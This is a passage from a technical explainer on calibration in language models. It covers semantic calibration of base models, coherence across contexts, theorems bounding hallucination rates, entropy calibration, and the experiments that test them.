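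−ln q_τ(y | x) = −ln q(y | x) − τ · [y gives the top answer] + ln(1 − π + π e^τ)

The square bracket is 1 if the true text gives the model's top answer and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0, the derivative of this loss with respect to τ is π minus the bracket. Its average over the group is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative τ lowers the average loss. The average loss is lowest at τ = −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per answer.

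If the top answer were right 70% of the time, the derivative would be zero. The loss is convex in τ, so no other value of τ could lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given B if and only if no correction of this type, with τ allowed to depend on the confidence, lowers its expected log loss. They call the second property local loss-optimality, and also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if it is nearly locally loss-optimal.

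The theorem also explains what went wrong with the inspection forms. Let B return "all yes" or "at least one no". The model that always gives 80% assigns "all yes" a probability of 11%, but the true probability is 50%. Correcting this probability would lower the model's loss by 0.49 nats per form, about half of the avoidable loss. Adjustments that use only the probability of the current token can't achieve this reduction, because the token probabilities are already calibrated.

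### Correcting an answer one token at a time

A language model can't change the probability of an answer directly, since it produces only next-token distributions. A network that learned the correction would have to spread it over all the tokens of the answer. Suppose that the network has already produced part of a reply, and let g(v) be the probability that the reply will end up giving the top answer if the next token is v. The corrected next-token distribution is proportional to

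q(v | x, reply so far) · (1 − g(v) + g(v) e^τ)

In the Canberra example, suppose experience shows that the 60% for Canberra should be 50%. The required factor e^τ is then 2/3. The value of g is 1 for a reply that begins with "Canberra" or "The", 0 for one that begins with "Sydney", and 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71, for one that begins with "It's".

| First token | Original probability | g | Corrected probability |
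|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.32 | 0 | 0.40 |
| It's | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 |
| The | 0.15 | 1 | 0.13 |

After "It's", the probability of Canberra must also fall, from 0.71 to 0.63. With these changes, the total for each city is 0.50.

To make the correction, the network needs an internal estimate of its confidence before the first token, which determines τ, and an estimate of how each possible token would change the chance of ending at the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected distribution from these estimates and the original next-token probabilities. Both estimates concern the answer the network is about to give, so it does not need to know the right one.

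From this they derive their main prediction, that a base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This seems easy for "What is the capital of France?" Calibration should fail for a long calculation whose answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet written.

### Over 650 evaluations

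Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on base models and versions with further training from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions with open-ended answers: school mathematics problems, harder problems mostly at competition level, trivia, and factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models got them wrong. Each prompt began with five solved examples, whose form led the model to answer with a single word or phrase, a complete sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The combinations came to more than 650 evaluations.

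The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A program extracted the final answer from short and step-by-step mathematics answers. A separate language model reduced each of the other replies to a short answer and, outside mathematics, also decided which answers meant the same thing. The semantic confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The researchers compared this confidence with accuracy on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, using a smoothed version of ECE that behaves roughly like the ordinary measure with bins 0.05 wide.

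Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. They were as well calibrated when answering in whole sentences as in single words, although sentences allow many more wordings. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and the calibration error of base models showed no relation to accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, but the theory gives no reason for semantic calibration to depend on size. Models given further training were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

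Measuring confidence with 50 samples makes a model look slightly more confident than it is, because the largest share in a sample tends to exceed the largest true probability. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the more common one makes up 56% of 50 samples on average. This bias matters only for questions where two or more answers nearly tie.

### When a model reasons first

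Base models that reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On the school problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but often far fewer than 50 samples gave it. Suppose that 30 samples reach 72 and the other 20 make different mistakes and get different numbers. The confidence in 72 is then 60%, although the most common answer is almost always right.

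A well-calibrated forecaster would give the answer 72 a probability of nearly 100%. To do this, the network would have to favour steps that lead to 72 from the start, but it arrives at 72 only by working through them. When the same models had to answer the same kinds of problem immediately, they got more answers wrong, but they were calibrated because their confidence was also lower. Step-by-step reasoning improves answers by letting the network do more computation, and that computation makes the final answer hard to predict at the beginning.

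Nakkiran and colleagues also directly measured how well models could predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and three styles of answer to the school mathematics problems, for 15 combinations in all. For each combination, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, to produce the final answer directly from the question. They trained it on the model's own sampled answers, 50 per question, whether right or wrong.

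Each adapter's score is the KL divergence between the model's real distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction, measured on 2,000 questions held out from training. This is the adapter's excess loss, which is its log loss minus the entropy of the model's answers.

Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Divergence and calibration error were both large when models answered step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only fifteen points from one family of models and one dataset. That is too little to separate the effect of how hard the answer is to predict from the effects of everything else that changes when a model reasons at length. The test needs no correct answers, so developers could use it to predict calibration on questions that nobody has marked.

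In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from the question alone, the chance that their own sampled answer would be correct. The training used 30 sampled answers per question. The largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions of the same kind, so a model's chance of success can be predictable before it writes anything. On other tasks, calibration was often poor.

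### The unproved steps and other limits

Nakkiran and colleagues describe their mechanism as a conjecture because only one part of it has a full proof, the equivalence between calibration and the absence of an improving correction.

The argument also assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the network to learn, which is unproved even for single outcomes. An earlier theorem supports only a weaker version, for a method that minimizes the loss over networks somewhat larger than those that can represent the correction. The gain from a correction is also small. In the example of a model that is 70% confident and 60% right, it is 0.023 nats over a whole answer, which training has to detect among the much larger losses of individual tokens.

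The proof shows that a small circuit can carry out the correction if it is given the probability of reaching the top answer at each point in the reply. It doesn't show that training would build such a circuit, or that a network can compute those probabilities. The adapter test is also a simplification, because it covers only predictions made before the first token.

Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the model's training distribution, and no base model is trained only on school mathematics or trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that web text is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each set of questions. They add that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of questions at once if it can tell which kind it is answering, since corrections can then differ between kinds. They don't expect their prediction to hold for a test made of common misconceptions,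 because the correct answers differ systematically from what people usually write.

Even where the mechanism works, it calibrates only the confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over answers would require a set of corrections too large for a network to learn from examples. The theory also does not cover a model that writes "I am 70% sure", because that number is a prediction of what a writer would put there. Finally, estimating the confidence requires dozens of replies to every question, which takes a lot of compute.

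Other ways of measuring confidence can give very different results for the same models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests into categories, with no solved examples in the prompt. The base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had ECEs of 0.22, 0.17 and 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested all three base models. The intent study used an approximate measure of confidence for free text, so part of the error may come from the measurement. Without solved examples to show what kind of text it is continuing, a base model may also spread probability over replies that aren't answers.

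### Related questions in separate contexts

Probabilities for related questions are coherent if they fit together. For example, a model that gives 70% to "the claim is true" should give 30% to "the claim is false". A user who acts on both probabilities might expect them to be coherent, but calibration doesn't compare them.

A model's predictions within a single context are always coherent. The probability of the texts that answer Canberra and the probability of all other texts add up to 1, however bad the model is. Nothing enforces coherence across contexts, because each term of log loss involves only one context and the token that followed it.

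A model can be calibrated on both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" and still be incoherent. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of claim, one true 90% of the time and the other true 10% of the time. When asked "Is it true?", the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds and gives yes a probability of 50% for both. When asked "Is it false?", it gives yes 10% for the first kind and 90% for the second. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities sum to 0.6 for the first kind and 1.4 for the second, instead of 1.

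Reporting the true next-token distribution p exactly wouldn't guarantee coherence across contexts. Someone who writes "The capital of Australia is not" is usually correcting a mistake, so "Sydney" is a very likely next word. The probabilities of "Sydney" after "is" and after "is not" are frequencies in two different groups of documents, so they don't have to sum to 1.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested such relations in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They generated statements from databases of facts and measured the probability of the last word. One test compares a statement with its negation, such as "a golden retriever is a dog" and "a golden retriever is not a dog", exactly one of which should hold. Another uses implication. If "a golden retriever is a dog" holds, "a golden retriever is a mammal"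 should hold too.

Raw next-token probabilities are a poor measure of whether a statement is true, because the probability is split among many sensible words. A small model assigned "airplane" a probability of 0.55% after "A computer is not an", even though the sentence is true. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiplied each word's odds by the number of plausible next words, estimated from the entropy of the distribution. A model passed a test if its adjusted probabilities satisfied the relation being tested better than random guessing would. For negation, one of the two adjusted probabilities had to be above one half and the other below.

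| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Negation tests passed, smallest and largest model | Implication tests passed, smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 12 billion | 18.5% and 19.2% | 79.7% and 45.2% |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion to 8 billion | 23.1% and 22.7% | 68.7% and 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 17.2% and 20.9% | 82.8% and 64.1% |

Models of every size failed most negation tests, and larger models did worse on implication, mainly because they gave more probability to the specific word, such as "dog", than to the general one, such as "mammal". Writers probably favor the specific word too, since few people would describe a golden retriever as a mammal, so a model that moves closer to p could do worse on this test. The negation results also depend on the adjustment, because a model fails whenever both adjusted probabilities fall below one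 half, even if it gives the true statement a much higher probability than the false one. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the adjustment, but the tests measure how a model completes sentences, which is only indirect evidence of whether it treats two statements as contradictory.

They describe all of their models as pretrained. The Llama models and most of the Gemma models have the names of released base versions. The Qwen3 names are less clear because they lack the word "Base", which Alibaba normally includes in the names of its base versions. The failures on negation appear in all three families, so they don't depend on this question.

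*Beyond calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026; not the 2022 paper with the same main title) tested coherence more directly, but not in base models. It used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label X, separate questions asked whether the label was X and whether it was not X, which gave 480 pairs. When measured by first-token probability, the two answers of Qwen3.8-27B had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both. When it wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average gap fell to 0.12. For Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities, the gap was 0.06.

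Jev's probabilities were also coherent within one context but not across several. When a single question asked which of the three labels applied, they always summed to 1. When a separate question asked about each label, they summed to 1.14 on average. These figures can't show how much of the incoherence comes from pretraining, because the researchers used the official release of Qwen3.8-27B with a chat format, and Jev's developer used reinforcement learning.

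## Calibration of factual claims

A model can assign calibrated probabilities and still write falsehoods. Suppose it has learned nothing about a certain person's birthday. Its expected log loss is lowest if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, since a date with a probability of 1/365 is right once in 365 cases. But the program that generates the text has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

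In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

### How often a model writes "I don't know"

A model can also reply "I don't know", but it minimises log loss by giving this reply only as often as it occurs in the training text. Suppose that people answering questions about little-known people's birthdays give the right date 90% of the time and write "I don't know" 10% of the time. If the model never learned a birthday, its best prediction is 10% for "I don't know" and 0.25% for each date. Its average log loss on such questions is 5.64 nats, and 89.8% of its sampled replies are false.

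Another model writes "I don't know" 99% of the time and makes a false statement only 1% of the time. But its average log loss is 9.46 nats, because the training text usually gives the date.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that error-free training text with plenty of "I don't know" replies would not solve most of the problem. In the example, if half of the writers replied "I don't know", half of the model's replies would still be false dates. Writers say "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, which is a poor guide to which facts the model lacks.

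Choosing the most probable text instead of sampling doesn't reliably help. In the example, the most probable whole reply is "I don't know", since each date has a probability of only 0.25%. But programs usually choose one token at a time. If "I don't know" had a probability of 5%, the most probable first token would be the name of a 31-day month, at about 8%, and the reply would be a date.

### Calibration over claims

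Kalai and Vempala (2024) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They defined calibration over claims instead of tokens because trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, have calibrated token probabilities but mostly write gibberish.

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, each document makes at most one claim. A model is calibrated if, for every group of claims to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals the claims' average frequency in the text. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 claims a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 10%. If these claims also make up 10% of the text, the model is calibrated on them, even if only ten of them appear there because the other 990 are false. In that case, 99% of the claims it writes from this group are false, which is 9.9% of everything it writes. Kalai and Vempala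 measure miscalibration as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and these averaged frequencies.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. Nothing in the training text helps to tell a true claim of this kind from a false one unless the text contains it, and there are vastly more false ones. A calibrated model must give unseen claims at least about as much total probability as they have in the text, and almost all of that probability falls on false claims. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

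share of false claims ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of true claims / number of false claims) − 7/√n

The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training documents, n. It estimates how often a new document will state a fact that the training text lacks. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you remove one document from the training set, the fact it states is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model gets the facts it saw once wrong. The model may have memorized all of them, and the errors come from facts it never saw.

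The predicted rate of invented facts depends on the kind of fact. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to published articles usually appear several times, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest other causes for invented references, such as too little capacity to store every title. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

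### The bound from 2025 and its calibration term

Kalai and colleagues later found a more general argument, which also covers questions and "I don't know" replies. For each question, they divide the plausible replies into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the test cases are valid replies from the text, and half are errors picked at random. If the classifier is wrong in a share m of cases, then

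error rate of generated replies ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Let A be the set of replies that the classifier accepts, the ones to which the model gives a high probability. The term δ compares the total probability of A under the model with its total frequency in the text:

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

The proof treats replies inside and outside A separately. Each error inside A adds 1/(2|E|) to m and more than twice that, over 1/|E|, to the error rate. Each valid reply outside A adds half of its text frequency to m. The total probability the model gives to replies outside A differs from their total text frequency by at most δ. The model gives each valid reply outside A a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these replies account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

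In the birthday example, E contains 364 false dates and V contains the right date and "I don't know". The threshold is 1/364, or 0.275%. Both models give every date a probability below that, so A contains only "I don't know" and m is 0.45.

| | Lowest-loss model | Model that nearly always writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 10% | 99% |
| Average log loss (nats) | 5.64 | 9.46 |
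| δ | 0 | 0.89 |
| Lower bound on false replies | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| Actual share of false replies | 89.8% | 1.0% |

Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason that it tends to calibrate a model's top answer. Multiply the model's probability for every reply in A by a factor s and rescale, as in the correction of the top answer. The average log loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln[1 − q(A) + s q(A)]

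The derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s in the right direction lowers the loss.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small for any class of models that can approximate such a rescaling. As with the top answer, this is plausible but unproved.

A small δ is a much weaker condition than ordinary calibration, because it compares only total probabilities, and at only one threshold. Suppose A contains two replies. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the text gives each 0.3. Both totals are 0.6, so δ is zero even though each probability is off by 0.2. A model that gives every plausible reply the same probability also has a δ of zero. Because the condition is weak, the bound applies to every calibrated model and to many miscalibrated ones.

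A developer can estimate δ by sampling replies from the text and from the model, then comparing the share of replies above the threshold in each sample. For large models, Kalai and colleagues offer less direct evidence by reproducing OpenAI's calibration plot for the GPT-4 base model, which covers multiple-choice answers. Kalai and Vempala used the same plot in 2024 and noted that it doesn't measure the calibration of generated claims.

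### If 20% of birthdays appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace the classifier's error by the share of facts seen once. With N training examples, each a question and a reply, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ S − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here S is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The bound rests on these premises:

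| Premise | Birthdays | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The training text contains no errors | Every date in the text is right | The model also learns the text's errors, so the rate is probably higher |
| The answers follow no pattern | A name doesn't reveal a birthday | The model can work out some answers it never saw, and the bound may not hold |
| Each answer has one wording | The question asks for a fixed date format | Kalai and colleagues expect more errors |
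| Users ask the same mix of questions as the text answers | People ask about celebrities as often as the text mentions them | Kalai and colleagues expect more errors |
| δ is small | The model gives dates about as often as the text does | The bound falls by δ |

Suppose S is 20%, K is 364 and N is 100 million. The corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so at least 18% minus δ of the model's replies are false. With a million examples, the second correction grows to 12 points and the bound drops to about 8% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result as at least 20%, which is approximately right for very large datasets.

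The bound is close to the best possible. A program can memorize every birthday in the training text, write "I don't know" as often as the text does, and otherwise guess a date. Its δ is zero, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

### A test with invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models and artificial data, in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once. They began with n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. These models produced more false statements when more facts appeared only once. Repeating 312 of the 5,000 training statements raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the share of false statements.

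They then trained four older language models further, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date and employer. The share of facts that appeared once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across datasets. In a test with T5-small on a dataset where this share was about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, miscalibration rose, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the rate of false statements remained higher.

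The theory predicts this trade-off but doesn't explain all the results. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's language models, repetition late in training increased the share of false statements, and repetition early in training reduced it by only 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition left the final share unchanged. The bound doesn't depend on when the repetition happens. The experiments used fine-tuning on one kind of artificial text, so they don't test whether the bound predicts how often a model pretrained on web text makes false claims.

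Miao and Kearns think repetition makes the models concentrate their probability on facts they have learned well, and warn that a model might then bring up the repeated facts when nobody asked about them.

### Objections and replies

Several writers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable, as in the 2024 *Scientific American* article "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. A program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Such a program has a large δ, and pretraining alone would not produce it.

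Another explanation for factual errors is that models write one word at a time. Once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it must give a date, whether or not it has learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues answer that people also produce words one at a time, and that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token distributions. Their bound therefore applies to any model that fits the distribution of the text, however it generates its output. In the 2024 paper, Kalai and Vempala conceded that the order of generation might matter for real transformers, which can do only a limited amount of computation per token.

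In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will remain unanswerable, such as those about birthdays that nobody has made public. This is their response to some people's hope that search tools and larger models will bring accuracy close to 100%.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model with substantial innovation produces false statements with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, so a miscalibrated model can avoid them only by mostly keeping to statements it has seen. More training data doesn't prevent these falsehoods as long as the model keeps going beyond the data. Calibration matters because it forces innovation when the training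 text lacks many of the facts in its source.

Das and Srivastava also point out that a "fact" in this theory is anything that the source of the text can produce. By this definition, a model whose training text comes from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The theorems are about truth only if we also assume that the source contains every relevant truth and no errors.

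The *Nature* version adds that a model should not hallucinate after further training and so "should be poorly calibrated". This refers to calibration against the frequencies of the training text. The example model that writes "I don't know" 99% of the time is badly calibrated in this sense, with a δ of 0.89, but it could still be right 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%.

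### The probability of a sentence and the truth of its claim

Log loss on text directly scores the probability of a sentence, not the probability that its claim is true. The false sentence "Sydney is Australia's capital" may well be more probable than the true sentence "The seat of Australia's federal government is the city of Canberra", because it is shorter and uses more common words.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured how well sentence probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It used 48,680 short statements in eight languages and 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters, each pair being a base model and a version with further training. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring statements by their log probability gave an AUROC of 0.725 in English,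 0.550 in Hindi, and 0.644 on average over the eight languages.

A comparison of two probabilities for the same sentence worked better. The researchers put a description of factual statements before the claim, then a description of non-factual ones, and measured how much more probable the claim was after the first. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a claim y is true are

ln [P(y | true) / P(y | false)] + ln [P(true) / P(false)]

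and the two measured probabilities stand in for the first fraction. The effect of a rare word or an unusual phrase is similar in both, so much of it cancels. This score reached 0.778 in English and 0.689 on average. Asking the model directly whether the statement was true, and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False", gave 0.744 and 0.694.

The new score also had the lowest average ECE of the methods compared, at 0.115. Its ECE was lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, but in those languages the score could hardly tell true claims from false ones and mostly stayed near 50%. The second fraction in the formula, the share of claims that are true in general, can't be determined from a claim's text. When the researchers assumed an equal split but made the actual split as uneven as 90 to 10, the ECE rose to about 0.4. With the correct share, it fell to as low as 0.04. Sentence probabilities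 contain information about truth, but converting them into probabilities of truth requires a second measurement and knowledge from outside the model.

### Confidence in words

When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", the number is a prediction of what a writer would put there. If the model matched p exactly, its stated confidence would therefore be as reliable as the writers'. If claims that people call 90% certain are true 75% of the time, claims that the model calls 90% certain would also be true 75% of the time.

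A model that lacks the writers' knowledge can be much less well calibrated than they are. People who state a birthday and add that they are certain have usually looked it up, so the date before "I'm certain" in the training text was nearly always correct. Pretraining therefore did little to make the model less likely to write "I'm certain" when it doesn't know the date. The phrase is a likely continuation even after a date that the model picked at random, which is right only once in 365 times.

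Kalai and colleagues note that even honest probabilities can sound strange, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. They propose testing whether a model answers only when it is confident enough. Each question includes a threshold t, and the model scores 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model raises its expected score by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets t = 0, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

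The *Nature* version tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At thresholds of 75% and 90% (penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer), all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Scores improved when the same model first wrote two independent answers and gave one only if it judged that they agreed.

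## Calibration of whole passages

A user may care about properties of a chatbot's whole answer, such as whether it contradicts itself or still makes sense after several hundred tokens. These are derived events too, and a model that gave the true distribution p in every context would be calibrated on all of them. A real model makes a small error at each token, and these errors can add up to a large one over a long passage. The model also generates from contexts that contain its own earlier output, and pretraining never scored its predictions in those contexts.

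### How errors add up with length

By the chain rule, the log loss of a passage is the sum of its token losses, so excess losses add up as well. If a model's excess loss averages ε nats per token, its excess loss over T tokens is Tε. This total is the KL divergence between the true distribution over passages and the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, it limits the error in the probability of any event A:

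|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(Tε/2)

With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.10 for one token and 0.71 for 50. For 200 tokens it is 1.41, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Real models are much further from p than this. If the excess loss is 0.8 nats per token, as the scaling formula suggests for a model with 7.75 billion parameters, the limit already exceeds 1 at three tokens.

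Pinsker's inequality bounds the worst case, and the error on a particular event can be far smaller. Suppose a passage consists of yes-or-no tokens, each independently "yes" half the time, and a model always assigns "yes" a probability of 60%. Its excess loss is 0.0204 nats per token.

| Derived event | True probability | Model's probability | Largest error Pinsker allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given token is yes | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
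| The first two tokens agree | 50% | 52% | 14 points |
| At least 28 of 50 tokens are yes | 24% | 77% | 71 points |
| At least 111 of 200 tokens are yes | 7% | 91% | no limit |

The error on the first two tokens is small and does not depend on the passage's length. The error on the totals grows with length because every token is wrong in the same direction. If the model gave "yes" 60% at odd positions and 40% at even ones, its excess loss would be the same, but its probability of at least 111 yeses would be within half a percentage point of the truth. It would still be wrong about other events. For example, it would give a probability of over 99% that odd positions have more yeses than even ones, when the true probability is a little under 50%.

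Training would easily correct errors this regular. The errors that remain in a language model vary with the context, and many cancel out in short events. This helps explain how a base model's short answers can be well calibrated despite a large excess loss.

### Whether the error has to grow

The growth with length depends on what the network can represent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound for log loss that doesn't depend on T. Suppose training chooses among K candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and sees n passages. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest log loss satisfies

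D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over passages and the true one. The model's probability for any event is off by at most D. With a million candidates, 10,000 passages and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.06, whether the passages are ten tokens long or ten thousand. The chain rule still holds, but longer passages provide more tokens to learn from, so the error per token can be smaller.

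No network represents the distribution of web text exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed cases where no candidate model matches the true distribution and minimizing log loss selects a poor one. Its squared distance from the truth is about T times that of the best candidate, up to the maximum possible distance, where T is the passage length in tokens. They also prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can fail in this way, so the problem isn't specific to log loss.

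A different method keeps errors from growing with length by comparing candidates on whole passages, but it requires too much computation to be practical. For a simplified kind of language model, Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. These are worst-case results, so they show that errors can grow with length but not how quickly they grow in practice.

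### Text that the model wrote itself

When a model generates text, a single strange token can create a context that rarely occurs in human text, where log loss barely constrains the model's predictions. Every later prediction also depends on that token. Researchers call the mismatch between training contexts and generated ones exposure bias.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies how far generated text can drift from human text when the loss is nearly perfect. Its extreme case is a model that generates from the true distribution but has a 1/T chance at each token of switching to random tokens for the rest of the passage.

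For passages of 1,000 tokens, the model's excess loss on human text is at most about 1 nat per passage, or 0.001 nats per token. Yet 63% of the passages it generates have switched to random tokens by the end, and about 37% of all the tokens it generates are random. Human passages practically never end in random tokens, so the model overestimates the probability of such an ending by 63 percentage points, close to the maximum of 71 points given by Pinsker's inequality.

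The fault barely increases log loss because human text never puts the model in the state where it generates random tokens. The loss increases only because the model assigns 0.1% probability to switching to that state at each step.

### Entropy calibration

One way to detect this drift is to compute the model's log loss −ln q on each text, then compare the average over human texts with the average over texts the model generates. The first average is the model's ordinary log loss, and the second is its entropy. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

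In the extreme example, suppose human text has an entropy of 1.2 nats per token and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model's log loss is still about 1.2 nats, but its average entropy over generated text is about 5.0 nats, because each random token contributes ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats.

An exact copy of p is entropy calibrated, but so are some very poor models, because entropy calibration checks only one average. Braverman and colleagues note that a model that always reports each token's overall frequency can't drift, because it ignores its context.

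Training tends to make a model's entropy match its log loss on training contexts, since a network can rescale its logits. Matching them on generated text would take a different adjustment, which raises the probability of each whole text to the power 1 + α and then rescales the probabilities of all possible texts to sum to 1. At α = 0, the derivative of the log loss with respect to α is

log loss − entropy over generated text

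If the entropy is too high, the derivative is negative, so a small positive α lowers the log loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that at the best α the adjusted model is entropy calibrated, meaning its entropy equals its log loss, and that its log loss is no higher than before. But a network can't easily learn this adjustment, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts.

They also limited how far apart the two quantities can be. For a model with excess loss ε per token and a vocabulary of V tokens, slightly mixed with uniform random text so that no passage has a probability near zero, the gap per token is at most

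√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln V + ln(1/ε)/T)

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the average of −ln q. For ε = 0.02 and V = 100,000, the bound exceeds 11.5 nats, the maximum entropy of a next-token distribution over that vocabulary, from 24 tokens onward. The example model that switches to random tokens shows that the bound can't be improved much in general. Later papers often shorten the bound to ε + √(εt) for the gap at step t, leaving out constants and the vocabulary size.

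### Measurements from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5

Braverman and colleagues measured the gap in four models. For GPT-2, log loss on test text was 3.17 nats per token, and entropy over its own long generations was 4.11. These correspond to perplexities of 23.7 and 61.2, where perplexity is e raised to the loss or entropy and can be read as the effective number of choices for the next token. In the other three models, entropy exceeded log loss by between 0.2 and 0.5 nats.

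Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model started from 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 more, for 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories written by Reddit users, and solutions to programming contests.

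Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from the first token to the last. Entropy on the models' own continuations began close to the log loss and then rose well above it. Entropy rose at a similar rate in small and large models for text, but more slowly in larger models for code.

Cao and colleagues modeled the gap between entropy and log loss as proportional to the number of parameters raised to a scaling exponent b. The exponent was about −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model with 70 times as many parameters would have a gap about 19% smaller on text and 72% smaller on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size than the older two. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families' developers used less diverse, higher-quality data late in pretraining, but the training details of three of the four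 families aren't public.

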